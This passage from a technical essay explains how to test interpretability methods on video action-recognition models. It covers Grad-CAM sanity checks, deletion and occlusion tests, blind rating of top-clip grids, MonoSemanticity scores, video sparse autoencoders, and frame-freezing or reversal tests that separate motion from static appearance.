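Multiplying the video by the Grad-CAM map therefore removed nearly all of the model's confidence. The map may have missed the evidence, or it may have left too little of the video visible. A map with the value 1 in every cell would leave the video unchanged, so its average drop would be 0%, better than both methods, even though it explains nothing. Any map that keeps more of the picture has the same kind of advantage. In the paper's indoor soccer example, the Grad-CAM++ map covers the entire pitch with emphasis on two players, while the Grad-CAM map covers only parts of a player's body.

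*Grad-CAM++* addresses this objection with a second test. It thresholds both methods' maps at the same quantile, keeps the pixels above the threshold at full brightness, and blacks out the rest. The remaining confidence was as high or higher for Grad-CAM++ at every quantile. This answers the objection well for still images, but the paper doesn't describe the test for video, so it's unclear how much of the gap on video comes from map size. The video comparison also has no random or central map to show what an uninformative map of similar size would score.

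### Randomising the model

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the clip. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each stage. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the model has learned. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new model until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a model trained on the true labels.

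Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back to the pixels, produced nearly the same maps even when every weight was random. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Grad-CAM passed both tests because its maps changed.

Grad-CAM passes the weight-randomisation test less clearly on one of Adebayo and colleagues' measures, structural similarity, which compares two pictures by their local patterns of brightness. As they randomised the weights, Grad-CAM's maps were among the most similar to the originals by this measure, alongside those of Guided Backpropagation. Perhaps coarse, smooth maps score as similar whatever they mark. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out the opposite mismatch, where a measure separates maps that look very similar to the eye. It is safer to inspect the maps and report more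 than one measure.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the weight test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. Passing it shows that the map depends on the weights, but not that it depends on them in the right way. For example, a program would pass if it used the weights to seed a random number generator and painted the resulting numbers over the clip.

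Trędowicz and colleagues tested Layer-CAM on VideoMamba by randomising all the model's weights. The new maps had a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.09 with the originals, so Layer-CAM clearly passed this test. But maps for the target class and for a randomly chosen class on the same clip had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.77, which means the maps were largely the same whichever class they were meant to explain.

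### Recent results for CAM methods

Deletion and insertion can test time and space separately. Trędowicz and colleagues ranked whole frames, then patches within each frame, then all cells together. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score for the small VideoMamba, with an average colour as the filler. COIN is a collection of instructional videos, and the MambaLRP method passes relevance backwards through the network.

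| Map and dataset | Temporal | Spatial | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, Kinetics-400 | −0.024 | −0.029 | −0.029 |
| Layer-CAM, Kinetics-400 | 0.049 | 0.241 | 0.258 |
| MambaLRP, Kinetics-400 | 0.139 | 0.536 | 0.547 |
| READ, Kinetics-400 | 0.144 | 0.433 | 0.452 |
| Random, COIN | −0.018 | −0.032 | −0.032 |
| Layer-CAM, COIN | 0.063 | 0.209 | 0.243 |
| MambaLRP, COIN | 0.253 | 0.564 | 0.610 |
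| READ, COIN | 0.298 | 0.467 | 0.547 |

Random maps score slightly below zero, probably because of how the steps are spaced. The 14 steps run from 1/16 to 14/16, so on average deletion leaves 8.5/16 of the clip in place, while insertion adds only 7.5/16.

Layer-CAM beats a random map in every column, but its temporal scores are low. On COIN, where annotators marked when each step of a task begins and ends, Layer-CAM's brightest frame fell inside the marked step in 17.7% of clips, compared with 44.3% for a random choice. This is consistent with Layer-CAM's bias toward the first frame, which persisted even on clips of pure noise. In the model trained on Kinetics-400, the frame scores for these clips still tended to fall from the first frame to the last. Running a few noise clips is an easy way to find such a bias before interpreting the timing of a map.

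These figures come from Layer-CAM, which weights each cell separately, on one family of state-space models. They don't show how well Grad-CAM would work on VideoMamba, let alone on a video transformer.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison for still images in *Does Explainability Transfer?* They tested 13 heat-map methods on eight networks, from a convolutional ResNet-50 to several kinds of transformer, using the same 1,000 images. They ranked the methods on each network by how often the brightest point fell inside a box around the object. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

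One of their two faithfulness measures tests whether altering hotter pixels changes the output more. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on the convolutional network ResNet-50, but only 0.052 on the transformer Swin-B and −0.093 on the transformer MaxViT-S. A good score on a convolutional network is therefore weak evidence that Grad-CAM will be faithful on a transformer.

The other measure didn't distinguish between the methods. It alters random sets of 224 pixels, which is under half a percent of the picture. On a smooth map, sets of such thinly scattered pixels all have nearly the same total heat, which may be why the scores clustered around zero. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these default settings, but the result is a good reason to remove whole cells when testing a coarse map.

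### Occlusion maps for video

To make an occlusion map, the researcher hides one region of the clip, runs the model, and uses the fall in the unit's score as that region's heat. Each value comes from a real change to the clip instead of from gradients, so the map can pick up differences that Grad-CAM misses. For the three units that combined a hand (activation 3) and a cup (activation 2), hiding each object gives the following results.

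| Unit | Fall with hand hidden | Fall with cup hidden | Fall with both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| hand + cup | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| max(0, hand + cup − 4) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| max(hand, cup) | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The first two units have identical Grad-CAM maps, but occlusion distinguishes them because hiding either object removes the second unit's entire score. Hiding one region at a time isn't always enough. In the third row, hiding one object lowers the score by 1 and hiding the other doesn't change it, but hiding both lowers it by 3.

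In video, a fixed box stops covering an object that moves. Uchiyama and colleagues therefore used masks that follow the movement. On R3D and UCF101, these masks scored 0.489 on insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.424 for fixed boxes and 0.426 for Grad-CAM. Spatio-Temporal Extremal Perturbation (STEP), which searches for a mask that varies smoothly over time, scored 0.414. On the transformer TimeSformer, tested on Kinetics-400, the moving masks scored 0.069, well above fixed boxes at 0.003 but no better than Grad-CAM at 0.071. Occlusion methods have an advantage in these tests because deletion measures almost the same thing that they use to build the map.

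Fixed boxes took 4.8 seconds per clip and STEP took 18.7, far longer than Grad-CAM. Both are still practical for one unit, as even STEP would finish a 25-clip grid in about eight minutes. Box occlusion is more efficient for studying many units, because each run with a hidden region gives new scores for all of them, while Grad-CAM needs a separate backward pass for each unit. It makes sense to compute Grad-CAM for the whole grid and occlusion maps for a few clips, then investigate any clip where the two disagree.

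### A bright tennis court

In *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024) computed Grad-CAM maps for the class "playing tennis" on Video Swin. In one clip, the map highlights the moving rackets. In another, it highlights the court but not the players, which they present as a limitation of the method.

If the heat map for a tennis clip is bright on the court rather than the players, the map may be wrong, or the model may be relying on the court. A model trained on Kinetics can often recognise tennis from the court alone, and a faithful map of such a model should be bright there. Replacing the court and the players in turn, and comparing the class scores, would help to decide between these explanations.

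| Court replaced | Players replaced | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls a lot | Score hardly falls | The model relies on the court, and the map is right |
| Score hardly falls | Score falls a lot | The map is wrong |
| Score falls a lot | Score falls a lot | The model needs both, and the map shows only half of this |
| Score hardly falls | Score hardly falls | Either is enough, or something else drives the score |

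The court covers much more of the picture than the players, so replacing all of it is not by itself a fair comparison with replacing the players. The researcher should also replace patches of court with the same total area as the players. Plain grey filler would make the players appear to float, so another real surface, such as a gym floor, is a better substitute. Clips of an empty court and of someone swinging a racket in a garden would provide a check that needs no filler.

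The replacement has to happen in the pixels because self-attention may have moved information about the players into the court's tokens by the last layer. Deleting those tokens would then lower the score even if the court itself didn't matter.

Saha and colleagues estimated how sensitive the class score was to chosen concepts, instead of running a deletion test. They found that moving rackets and players mattered more in the last layer than still ones. They did not include the court among their concepts, so the question about the dark players remains open.

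### From class scores to hidden units

Nearly all the evidence above concerns class scores. Deletion, insertion and occlusion tests apply directly to hidden units too, because they need only a number to measure before and after a change. Competition between classes complicates these tests for class probabilities, but most hidden units don't compete with each other, except for features in a TopK SAE.

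The published scores for explaining a class such as "playing tennis" are weak evidence of how well a method explains a channel halfway down the network, which may respond to something smaller or briefer. Units also have no common scale, so the researcher should divide each score by the original clip's score before averaging over clips. For a rectified unit, recording the value before the rectifier shows whether further deletions have an effect.

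Weight randomisation should start with the unit's own weights and work back towards the input, because randomising the layers after the unit can't change its map. The label test fails because, as with remove-and-retrain, the new model has no matching unit.

The researcher can also compute maps on one clip for the unit and for twenty others in the same layer. If the maps are nearly all alike, they probably reflect the clip or the architecture more than any particular unit. Units with the same trigger should have similar maps, so it's best to choose comparison units whose top clips look different.

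## Judging whether the top clips share something

A unit's top clips are visually coherent if they share a recognisable property that random clips from the same corpus lack. Nine clips of a hand pushing a cup are coherent in a corpus of general web video. If every video in the corpus shows a hand pushing a cup, the researcher learns nothing from the same nine clips, because any nine clips would look like that.

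A coherent grid is evidence that the unit's highest responses pick out something people can name, at least among the clips in this corpus. It doesn't show which of the shared properties the unit responds to. Later tests start from a guess based on the grid, so it's worth checking that the coherence is real.

Incoherence has several possible causes.

| Why the clips may seem unrelated | What to check |
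|---|---|
| The unit is polysemantic | Whether the clips fall into a few groups that are each coherent |
| People overlook what the clips share, such as slight camera shake | Measurements of motion, brightness and sharpness, compared with random clips |
| The unit score selects the wrong clips | A second grid, ranked by a different score |
| The unit is dead, meaning that it never activates | Whether any clip scores above zero |

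A dead unit is the easiest to recognise because every clip scores zero, so the "top" nine are just the ones the software listed first. Polysemantic units are harder to recognise. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) describes a neuron that fires for both cellphones and rulers. A grid of five phones and four rulers may look unrelated at first, although each group is clear.

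### Blind raters

A researcher who knows that a grid shows a unit's top clips expects to find a pattern in it, and usually will. Blind rating removes that expectation. The researcher mixes the real grid with nine random ones, all with the same layout and one clip per video, and asks a rater to pick the grid whose clips have the most in common. A rater who guesses will pick the real grid one time in ten. If three raters guess, each with a different set of random grids, all three will pick the real one one time in a thousand.

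Each rater should see different random grids because nine random clips sometimes look alike by chance. If every rater saw the same misleading grid, they would all make the same mistake, and their agreement would be weaker evidence.

Raters should also write down what the clips share before they learn which grid was real. If all three choose correctly but write "hands", "kitchens" and "something moving left", the top clips do differ from random ones, but there is still no agreed description of the unit. Near-duplicate clips have to be removed before the test, because raters could pick out the real grid from the repetition alone.

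A stricter control replaces the random grids with top-clip grids for randomly weighted mixtures of the layer's channels. If raters find these grids just as coherent as the unit's, the coherence comes from the layer as a whole and is weak evidence about the particular unit.

### How often chance produces agreement

Dataset labels make it possible to calculate a chance rate. Suppose a unit is meaningless, so its top nine clips from Something-Something v2 are effectively random, and suppose that the dataset's 174 action templates are equally common. Three given clips share a template with probability 1/174², since the first can have any template and the other two have to match it. Nine clips contain 84 sets of three, so the chance that some three share a template is about

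$$\binom{9}{3}\times\frac{1}{174^2} = \frac{84}{30{,}276} \approx 0.28\%.$$

At that rate, a layer with 2,048 meaningless units would contain about six such grids. A researcher who browsed the whole layer could fill a figure with them.

Unequal class sizes make triple matches more likely by chance, because the probability of a triple match within a class grows with the cube of the class's frequency. A template that covers 2% of the clips has about 3.5 times an equal share, so it produces triple matches about 42 times as often as a template with an equal share.

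One correction is to require more matching clips. The probability that four of nine clips match by chance is about 126/174³, or 0.0024%, so a layer of 2,048 units would have an expected 0.05 such units. Another is to split the corpus in two, find promising units in the first half, and draw new grids for them from the second. For a meaningless unit, the probability that its new grid would contain three clips of the same template as the first is about 0.0016%. If six units passed the first round by luck, the chance that any of them would pass the second is about one in 10,000.

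People looking at a grid consider many properties besides the action template. A wooden table, a left hand or a red object might each appear in a fifth of the corpus. A property that common appears in at least five of nine random clips about 2% of the time. If a viewer would notice any of 50 such properties, and they occur independently, 63% of random grids will have at least one that most of the clips share. Nobody can list in advance everything a viewer might notice, so comparing with random grids is more reliable than calculating a chance rate.

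### Testing a description on other clips

A description will naturally fit the clips used to write it, so it is useful to check whether it also fits other top clips and excludes random ones.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies this idea to image SAEs. It takes the ten images that activate a feature most and uses a captioning model to describe every patch of each image. A language model receives the captions and activations for five of the images and proposes what the feature responds to. It then predicts the activation of each patch in the other five images and in five random ones.

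Chance can strongly affect a result based on only ten test images. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses 50 examples to write each description and 200 different ones to score it. Half of the examples activate the feature strongly and half don't activate it at all.

For a video unit, a researcher could write a description from ten of the top 20 clips, then mix the other ten with ten random clips. Someone who has seen only the description marks the clips that fit it. "A hand touching an object" would probably fit all ten top clips, but in Something-Something v2 it would fit most of the random ones too. The result therefore has to count both kinds of mistake, as the F1 score does:

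$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Here *TP* is the number of top clips marked as fitting, *FP* is the number of random clips wrongly marked as fitting, and *FN* is the number of top clips missed. A perfect score is 1. On a balanced test, marking every clip as fitting gives 20/(20 + 10), or 0.67, so an F1 of 0.7 is barely better than the score for a description that fits everything.

Even a perfect score would only show that the description separates the top clips from random ones. Clips from the rest of the unit's activation range need a separate test.

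### The MonoSemanticity score

Blind rating takes too long for thousands of units, so researchers also use automatic measures. The MonoSemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues introduced for images, replaces the rater with a pretrained image encoder. The encoder turns each image into an embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

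Let $s_{nm}$ be the similarity of clips $n$ and $m$, and let $\tilde a_n$ be the unit score of clip $n$, rescaled so that the lowest score in the corpus becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The MonoSemanticity score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by how strongly both clips activate the unit:

$$MS = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

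Suppose clips A, B and C have rescaled scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.1. A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and C has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. The weights are 0.8 for the pair A and B, 0.1 for A and C, and 0.08 for B and C, so the weighted average similarity is 0.756/0.98 ≈ 0.77. The plain average similarity is only 0.43, because it gives C as much influence as A or B.

Pach and colleagues describe a weighted average, but the formula in their paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that divisor, a feature that fires on a few images out of thousands would score almost zero no matter how similar those few were. They report scores of up to 1.00 for SAE features, so they presumably divided by the total weight.

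When the average covers a whole corpus, the score tends to be higher for units that are rarely active. If a unit's rescaled score is 1 on 100 clips and 0.4 on another 9,900, pairs of top clips carry only about 0.06% of the weight, so the unit's score would be close to the average similarity of the corpus even if the top 100 were nearly identical. In CLIP, the best ordinary neuron in each layer that Pach and colleagues tested scored 0.01, while the best features of one type of SAE scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Sparsity probably accounts for some of that gap. Averaging over the top clips alone avoids this problem.

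Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgment by showing people two sets of top images and asking which was more focused on a single concept. Seventy-one people took part, and each of the 1,000 questions received three answers. The majority agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases overall, and in 93.5% when the two sets' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9. When the scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was 55.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so small differences in MonoSemanticity are not worth interpreting.

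A single average also can't distinguish a polysemantic unit from a vague one. If five clips show phones and four show rulers, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between them, the average over all pairs is 0.46, but nine loosely related clips could have the same average. A table of all the pairwise similarities would show the two groups.

The score also depends on the encoder. An image encoder mostly compares how things look, so it may give a low score to clips of a ball, a cup and a car all moving right, although a person would see the connection at once.

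### Action purity and overlap

Action purity is the fraction of a feature's top clips that belong to their most common action class. If four of eight clips show pushing and the others show four different actions, the purity is 4/8. Purity is never zero, because the most common class always has at least one clip. For eight random clips from 174 equally common classes, it averages about 1.15/8.

Top clips can share something even when purity is low. Dokme and Vishwanath show a feature that activates on flat surfaces in videos of holding, pushing, pouring and dropping. Its purity would be low because the actions differ, but a viewer could easily see the flat surfaces in all the clips.

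Overlap is the extent to which two features share top clips, usually measured by the Jaccard index, the number of clips in both sets divided by the number in either. A high value means the two features may be near-copies, in which case it would be wrong to count them as separate discoveries.

Low overlap is much less informative, because features with no meaning would also show it. Two random sets of 100 clips from a corpus of 10,000 share about one clip on average, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.005. So the indices below 0.01 that Dokme and Vishwanath found don't confirm, as they concluded, that their features divide the input into distinct concepts.

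### Sparse autoencoders on video

Dokme and Vishwanath's study is the most detailed use of these measures on video. They trained SAEs on the final layers of DINOv2 and VideoMAE, each with 6,144 features and 10,000 training clips. The main dataset was Something-Something v2. They compared an ordinary SAE with five variants trained to activate the same features at neighbouring positions, or to group features into a small general set and a larger detailed one.

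Dokme and Vishwanath first computed MonoSemanticity with embeddings from the model under study. VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97, and DINOv2's scored 0.32 to 0.37. When they measured similarity with CLIP instead, both models' features scored about 0.68, so VideoMAE's no longer looked more coherent.

This is probably because each model has its own scale of similarity. If VideoMAE gives almost any two clips similar embeddings, almost any set of clips will score highly in its space. Dokme and Vishwanath concluded that scores from a model's own space can be compared within that model but not between models. They attribute the problem to the protocol of Pach and colleagues, but Pach and colleagues scored CLIP's features with a separate encoder, DINOv2.

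Whether 0.68 is a high score depends on what random sets of clips would score under CLIP, which the main text doesn't report. That baseline could be quite high, because CLIP often gives unrelated pictures fairly similar embeddings and Something-Something clips have more in common than most. If random sets scored 0.65, a score of 0.68 would be less than a tenth of the way from random to perfect similarity, but if they scored 0.40, it would be almost halfway.

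The scores give some reason for caution because all 12 combinations of model and SAE variant fell between 0.668 and 0.683 under CLIP, as one would expect if the score mostly reflected the corpus. A simple check is to shuffle which clip goes with which activation and recompute the score many times, which gives the range that chance produces with the same weights.

The purity results are weak, but they can be compared with a chance rate. For the top 50 features of the ordinary SAE on DINOv2, an average of 1.36 of eight clips showed the most common action, slightly more than the 1.15 for random clips. One of the variants averaged 1.74, and its best feature had four of eight clips from the same action. If all action classes were equally common, about one in 1,500 sets of 50 features would contain a match that good by chance. Most of these features therefore seem to have little to do with particular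 actions, though a few may be related to one.

A coherent grid also doesn't guarantee that a feature will stay active while its trigger is in view. One variant reduced the flicker described earlier, raising the correlation between consecutive frames (lag-1 autocorrelation) from 0.277 to 0.462, above the 0.435 of DINOv2's original features. But its MonoSemanticity score was 0.344, about the same as the ordinary SAE's 0.359.

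Dokme and Vishwanath also tested whether the features help to predict actions. They trained a linear classifier on the SAE features, then set the ten features with the largest weights to zero without retraining the classifier. With the SAE variant that encourages consecutive frames to share features, accuracy fell from 20.2% to 10.9%. Zeroing ten random features did not lower accuracy.

This drop is larger than with the ordinary SAE, where zeroing the top ten features lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point. For each variant, Dokme and Vishwanath used the trained version most sensitive to this kind of removal, so the drops are probably larger than usual. The larger drop also shrank as they removed more features, with accuracy at 13.4% without the top 50 and 16.1% without the top 100. They attribute a similar recovery in the ordinary SAE to features with positive and negative weights interacting.

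The test shows that the added classifier relied on those ten features. It does not show whether their top clips look alike or whether DINOv2 itself uses the features for anything.

### Descriptions written by models

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and produce text, can now describe every feature in a layer. They make the same mistakes as people looking at a grid, but thousands of times because they describe so many features.

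Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, had two such models describe features of their own image encoders from the five images that activated each feature most. In one version, a heat map on each image showed where the feature was active. In another, a mask hid everything outside that area. For comparison, they also gave the model a blank white image while artificially activating the feature, and asked the model what it saw.

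They then examined the 300 features for which these methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active patches. With heat maps, each model named an animal for 125 features that the blank-image method described as background. With masks, the counts were 23 and 19. In one example, the description based on the top images was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the blank-image method described thin, intertwining branches. These were the most extreme features, so 125 in 300 isn't the error rate for the whole layer. A model might make the same mistake on video, describing the hand and cup when the unit responds to the table.

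Another of their tests can miss this mistake. They generated new images from each description and measured how often these activated the feature more than random images did. For Gemma 3, descriptions written with heat maps scored 0.791 and those written with masks scored 0.723, where 0.5 is chance. However, a generated picture of a bird on a branch also contains a branch, so it can activate a branch feature even though the description puts the bird first. To find out which of the two activates the feature, the researcher would need pictures of birds without branches and branches without birds.

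*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a similar example. A vision-language model received an image and a copy with a heat map that marked wood texture in the background, but the model described the ring in the foreground.

A label can also be wrong because the list of possible labels lacks a better one. When Zaigrajew and colleagues chose labels from a fixed vocabulary, their method first labeled one neuron "pool table". It then used a language model to propose more labels and generated images for each, and the neuron responded more strongly to weightlifting.

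The way a pipeline selects examples can also create the coherence a researcher is looking for. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) ranks reference images by activation multiplied by how well the active region overlaps a meaningful segment of the image. This favours images that are easy to describe, which is sensible for writing clear labels but inflates any later count of how many features have coherent examples.

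### Adding heat maps to the examples

Heat maps might still help a model write better descriptions, since they show it where to look. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with and without heat maps and reported that adding them typically raised F1 by about 0.2, but it called this an early result and gave no table of scores. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figure, still as an early result, and uses automatic descriptions only as a qualitative check.

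A gain of 0.2 in F1 would be substantial. On a test with five top examples and five random ones, a description that fits three of the top examples and one random example has an F1 of 0.67. If it fits all five top examples and one random example, its F1 is 0.91.

The experiment differs from using Grad-CAM on a video unit, though. The features came from the language part of a vision-language model, and the examples were still images with questions. The heat maps showed the attention of the heads most responsible for each feature, rather than gradients with respect to a unit score. Each description was based on at most five examples.

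The scoring may also have favoured the version with heat maps, because the model that checked each description saw the maps as well as the images. If maps for the top examples had one compact bright area and maps for the random examples were diffuse, the checker could have told the two sets of examples apart without a good description.

A fairer comparison on video would give Grad-CAM maps only to the model that writes the description, and plain clips to the model that checks it. A third set of descriptions, written with maps from other units, would show whether the maps help because they mark the right place or whether any bright patch would help.

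## Telling a response to motion from a response to a still image

Clips of the same action usually share much more than the action. Swimming clips also show water, lane ropes and bare shoulders, and the camera often follows the swimmer from the side. A grid of nine swimming clips looks equally coherent whether the unit responds to the arm stroke or to blue water in any single frame. Blind raters can't tell which it is, because "swimming" correctly describes the grid in both cases.

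Action recognition models often rely on the water. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) calls this static bias and traces part of it to training videos in which particular scenes and movements repeatedly occur together. The clips in the grid usually come from those same videos.

### A heat map that follows a moving object

A heat map can follow a moving object even if the unit doesn't respond to motion. Suppose a unit detects cups in each frame separately. If a cup slides across the table, each frame shows it in a new place, so the bright spot moves with it. This happens whether the researcher averages the gradients frame by frame or over the whole clip.

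*Insights from Visual Cognition* uses maps like this to argue that its video transformer perceives motion. In one scene, the camera moves past a stationary object, and the bright area shifts with the object. In the other, the camera is still, and the bright area changes as a different object collapses. Video Swin's bright area stays in the centre in both. The two models' maps behave differently on these scenes, but that doesn't show that the new model uses motion, since a cup detector run on separate frames would also pass both tests.

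The paper's accuracy figures are better evidence. Its smallest model beats the smallest Video Swin by 2.7 points on Something-Something v2, where the order of frames matters a lot, but by only 0.7 points on Kinetics-400. This suggests that the model as a whole uses temporal information better, but it doesn't show what caused the bright areas. Finding that out would require changing the motion in the two scenes and running the model again.

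### Six changes to a clip

Most of these changes are easy to make. The table shows how each change should affect the unit score for a clip of a hand pushing a cup to the right. The static unit responds to cups, the motion unit to movement in any direction, and the direction-selective unit to rightward movement.

| Change | Static unit | Motion unit | Direction-selective unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one frame | Same, if the frame shows the cup | Falls | Falls |
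| Shuffle the frames | Same | Falls or rises | Usually falls |
| Reverse the frames | Same | Same | Falls |
| Change the speed | Same | May change | May change |
| Keep the motion, change the appearance | Falls | Same | Same |
| Keep the table, remove the hand and cup | Falls | Falls | Falls |

A clip's score can fall slightly after an edit and still count as the same. The researcher picked these clips because they score unusually high, so almost any edit will lower their scores a little. The fall after a harmless edit, such as shifting the picture by a few pixels, shows how large a fall to ignore.

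**Repeating one frame** removes all movement. For a unit that treats every frame separately, there is an exact prediction. If $f(x_t)$ is the unit's response to frame $t$ and the unit score is a mean over time, then

$$S(\text{clip}) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{t=1}^{16} f(x_t) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{t=1}^{16} S(\text{frame } t \text{ repeated}).$$

If the score is a maximum, the clip's score equals the highest of the 16 frozen scores instead. Testing only one frozen frame can mislead. If a hand is visible in four of the 16 frames and produces a response of 8 in each, the clip's mean score is 2, but each frozen clip scores either 8 or 0. The average of all 16 frozen scores is 2, as predicted. Running all 16 frozen versions of 25 clips takes 400 runs.

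Freezing a clip also reveals which units respond to motion blur. A fast-moving hand leaves a streak in a single frame, and a unit that responds to the streak will look like a motion detector on ordinary video, but its score stays the same when the clip is frozen.

**Shuffling** keeps every frame but changes the order. After a random shuffle of 16 frames, only about one frame is still followed by the same frame as before, so the cup appears to jump around the table. A unit that responds to any change may then score higher, so a large rise is as much evidence against a static unit as a large fall. It's best to average over several random orders. Shuffling blocks of four frames also helps because it keeps short movements while breaking up a longer sequence such as reach, touch and push.

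Reversing the clip is a gentler test because it preserves every frame and the size of every change between neighbouring frames. If the score falls, the unit's response depends on frame order, but the unit doesn't necessarily prefer rightward movement. It might respond to contact followed by movement, a sequence that reversal also undoes. Mirroring the picture left to right helps to distinguish these explanations, because it flips the direction of movement but keeps the order of events.

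| What the unit responds to | Original | Mirrored | Reversed | Mirrored and reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hand to the left of a cup | High | Low | High | Low |
| Rightward movement | High | Low | Low | High |
| Contact, then movement | High | High | Low | Low |

Left and right may be too few directions to test. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports layers in which most units are strongly tuned to direction, with preferred directions covering the full circle. A unit that prefers upward movement might respond weakly and equally to left and right, and appear to have no preference. Clips of the same object moving in eight or more directions would reveal the unit's preference.

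Changing the speed is easiest if the source video is long enough. Taking every second frame doubles the speed. Showing each frame twice halves it but makes the movement stutter, so interpolated frames are better. A static unit's response should hardly change as long as the same things stay in view. A motion unit may respond most strongly to one speed, so testing only double speed could make it look as though it doesn't respond to motion.

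**Keeping the motion and changing the appearance** usually means repainting the video in other colours and textures, or replacing it with moving dots. If the score stays high, colour and texture weren't responsible, although the unit could still be responding to shape, since a repainted hand keeps its outline. If the score falls, the unit may need a familiar object as well as motion.

There is some evidence that video networks often combine motion with appearance. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) used natural videos to train decoders to read the direction of motion from video networks and from recordings of macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. When tested on versions of the videos with the objects' appearance removed, the decoders using the video networks fell to chance, while those using the macaque recordings stayed accurate. The networks' direction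 signal evidently depended on appearance in some way. A unit that loses its score both when the clip is frozen and when it is repainted may therefore need motion and appearance together, in which case both "cup detector" and "motion detector" would be the wrong name for it.

### Removing the actor or the background

Removing the hand and cup from the clip is a good way to test whether a unit responds to the table, because if it does, its score should stay high. A drop in the score is hard to interpret, since the edit removes both the objects and their movement. Filling in the removed area badly can also leave a faint outline that still moves.

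The opposite edit keeps the actor and replaces the background. Two test sets for whole models, SCUBA and SCUFO, use this edit. SCUBA puts the original actors in front of new backgrounds, and SCUFO also freezes the clips to remove the motion. According to *ALBAR* (2025), high accuracy on SCUBA indicates little reliance on the background, and low accuracy on SCUFO indicates little reliance on the actor's static appearance.

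The same two tests work for a hidden unit. If its score stays high with a new background but drops sharply when the new clip is frozen, the unit depends on movement in the foreground. If the score stays high in both cases, the actor's appearance is enough to activate the unit. The frozen version matters because changing the background leaves the actor's clothing in place. *ALBAR* describes a baseline model that chose the wrong action for a person in an unusual scene, probably because of a baseball uniform.

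### Learning which frames to freeze

Freezing a whole clip can show that movement matters, but not when in the clip it matters. Mänttäri and colleagues searched for the shortest stretch of a clip that would lower a model's class score when frozen. They compared I3D with a C-LSTM, a convolutional network with a memory updated frame by frame, so information travels only forwards in time. They trained both from scratch on Something-Something v2 and on KTH, a small dataset of six actions, including clapping and running, filmed against plain backgrounds.

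They began by reversing every validation clip. The figures are F1 scores, and higher is better.

| Dataset and order | I3D | C-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Something-Something, forwards | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Something-Something, reversed | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| KTH, forwards | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| KTH, reversed | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Both models clearly depend on frame order for Something-Something. A reversed clip of "moving something from left to right" shows movement from right to left, which makes its original label wrong, so the fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the models made a mistake.

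Mänttäri and colleagues attribute the small fall on KTH to the actions having distinct spatial features. That is plausible, but clapping also looks much the same backwards, so a model that relied entirely on movement could have done just as well on the reversed clips. Freezing the clips distinguishes these explanations.

Their freeze mask gives each frame $t$ a value $m_t$ between 0 and 1. The altered frame $x'_t$ is a mixture of the original frame and the altered frame before it:

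$$x'_t = (1-m_t)\,x_t + m_t\,x'_{t-1}.$$

A run of ones therefore holds the picture still, and a run of zeros leaves it alone. The search adjusts the mask by gradient descent, for 300 steps, to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_t |m_t| + \lambda_2 \sum_t |m_{t+1}-m_t|^{\beta} + F_c.$$

Here $F_c$ is the class score for the altered clip. The first term penalises long masks, and the second penalises masks that switch on and off. The reverse mask plays each selected stretch backwards. If it selects frames 6 to 9, the model receives frame 5, then 9, 8, 7, 6, then 10.

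Three of their results, from two clips, happen to match the three kinds of unit in the first table.

| Clip and model | Original class score | After freezing | After reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clapping, C-LSTM | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Clapping, I3D | 0.999 | 0.026 | 0.999 |
| Turning the camera downwards, I3D | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

I3D seems to need movement to recognise clapping, but the movement can run forwards or backwards. To recognise the camera turn, it also needs the frames in the right order. The C-LSTM's clapping score seems not to depend on motion, but its mask covered only part of the clip, so some clapping may have remained. Freezing the whole clip would show whether the score depends on motion.

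Across 1,575 Something-Something clips from eleven classes, the average mask covered 6.2 of 16 frames for I3D and 9.9 for the C-LSTM. On KTH, it covered 10.6 of 32 frames for I3D and 15.2 for the C-LSTM. Mänttäri and colleagues conclude that I3D responds to shorter, more specific events. In one clip of two objects moving past each other, I3D's mask covers only the frames where they first pass.

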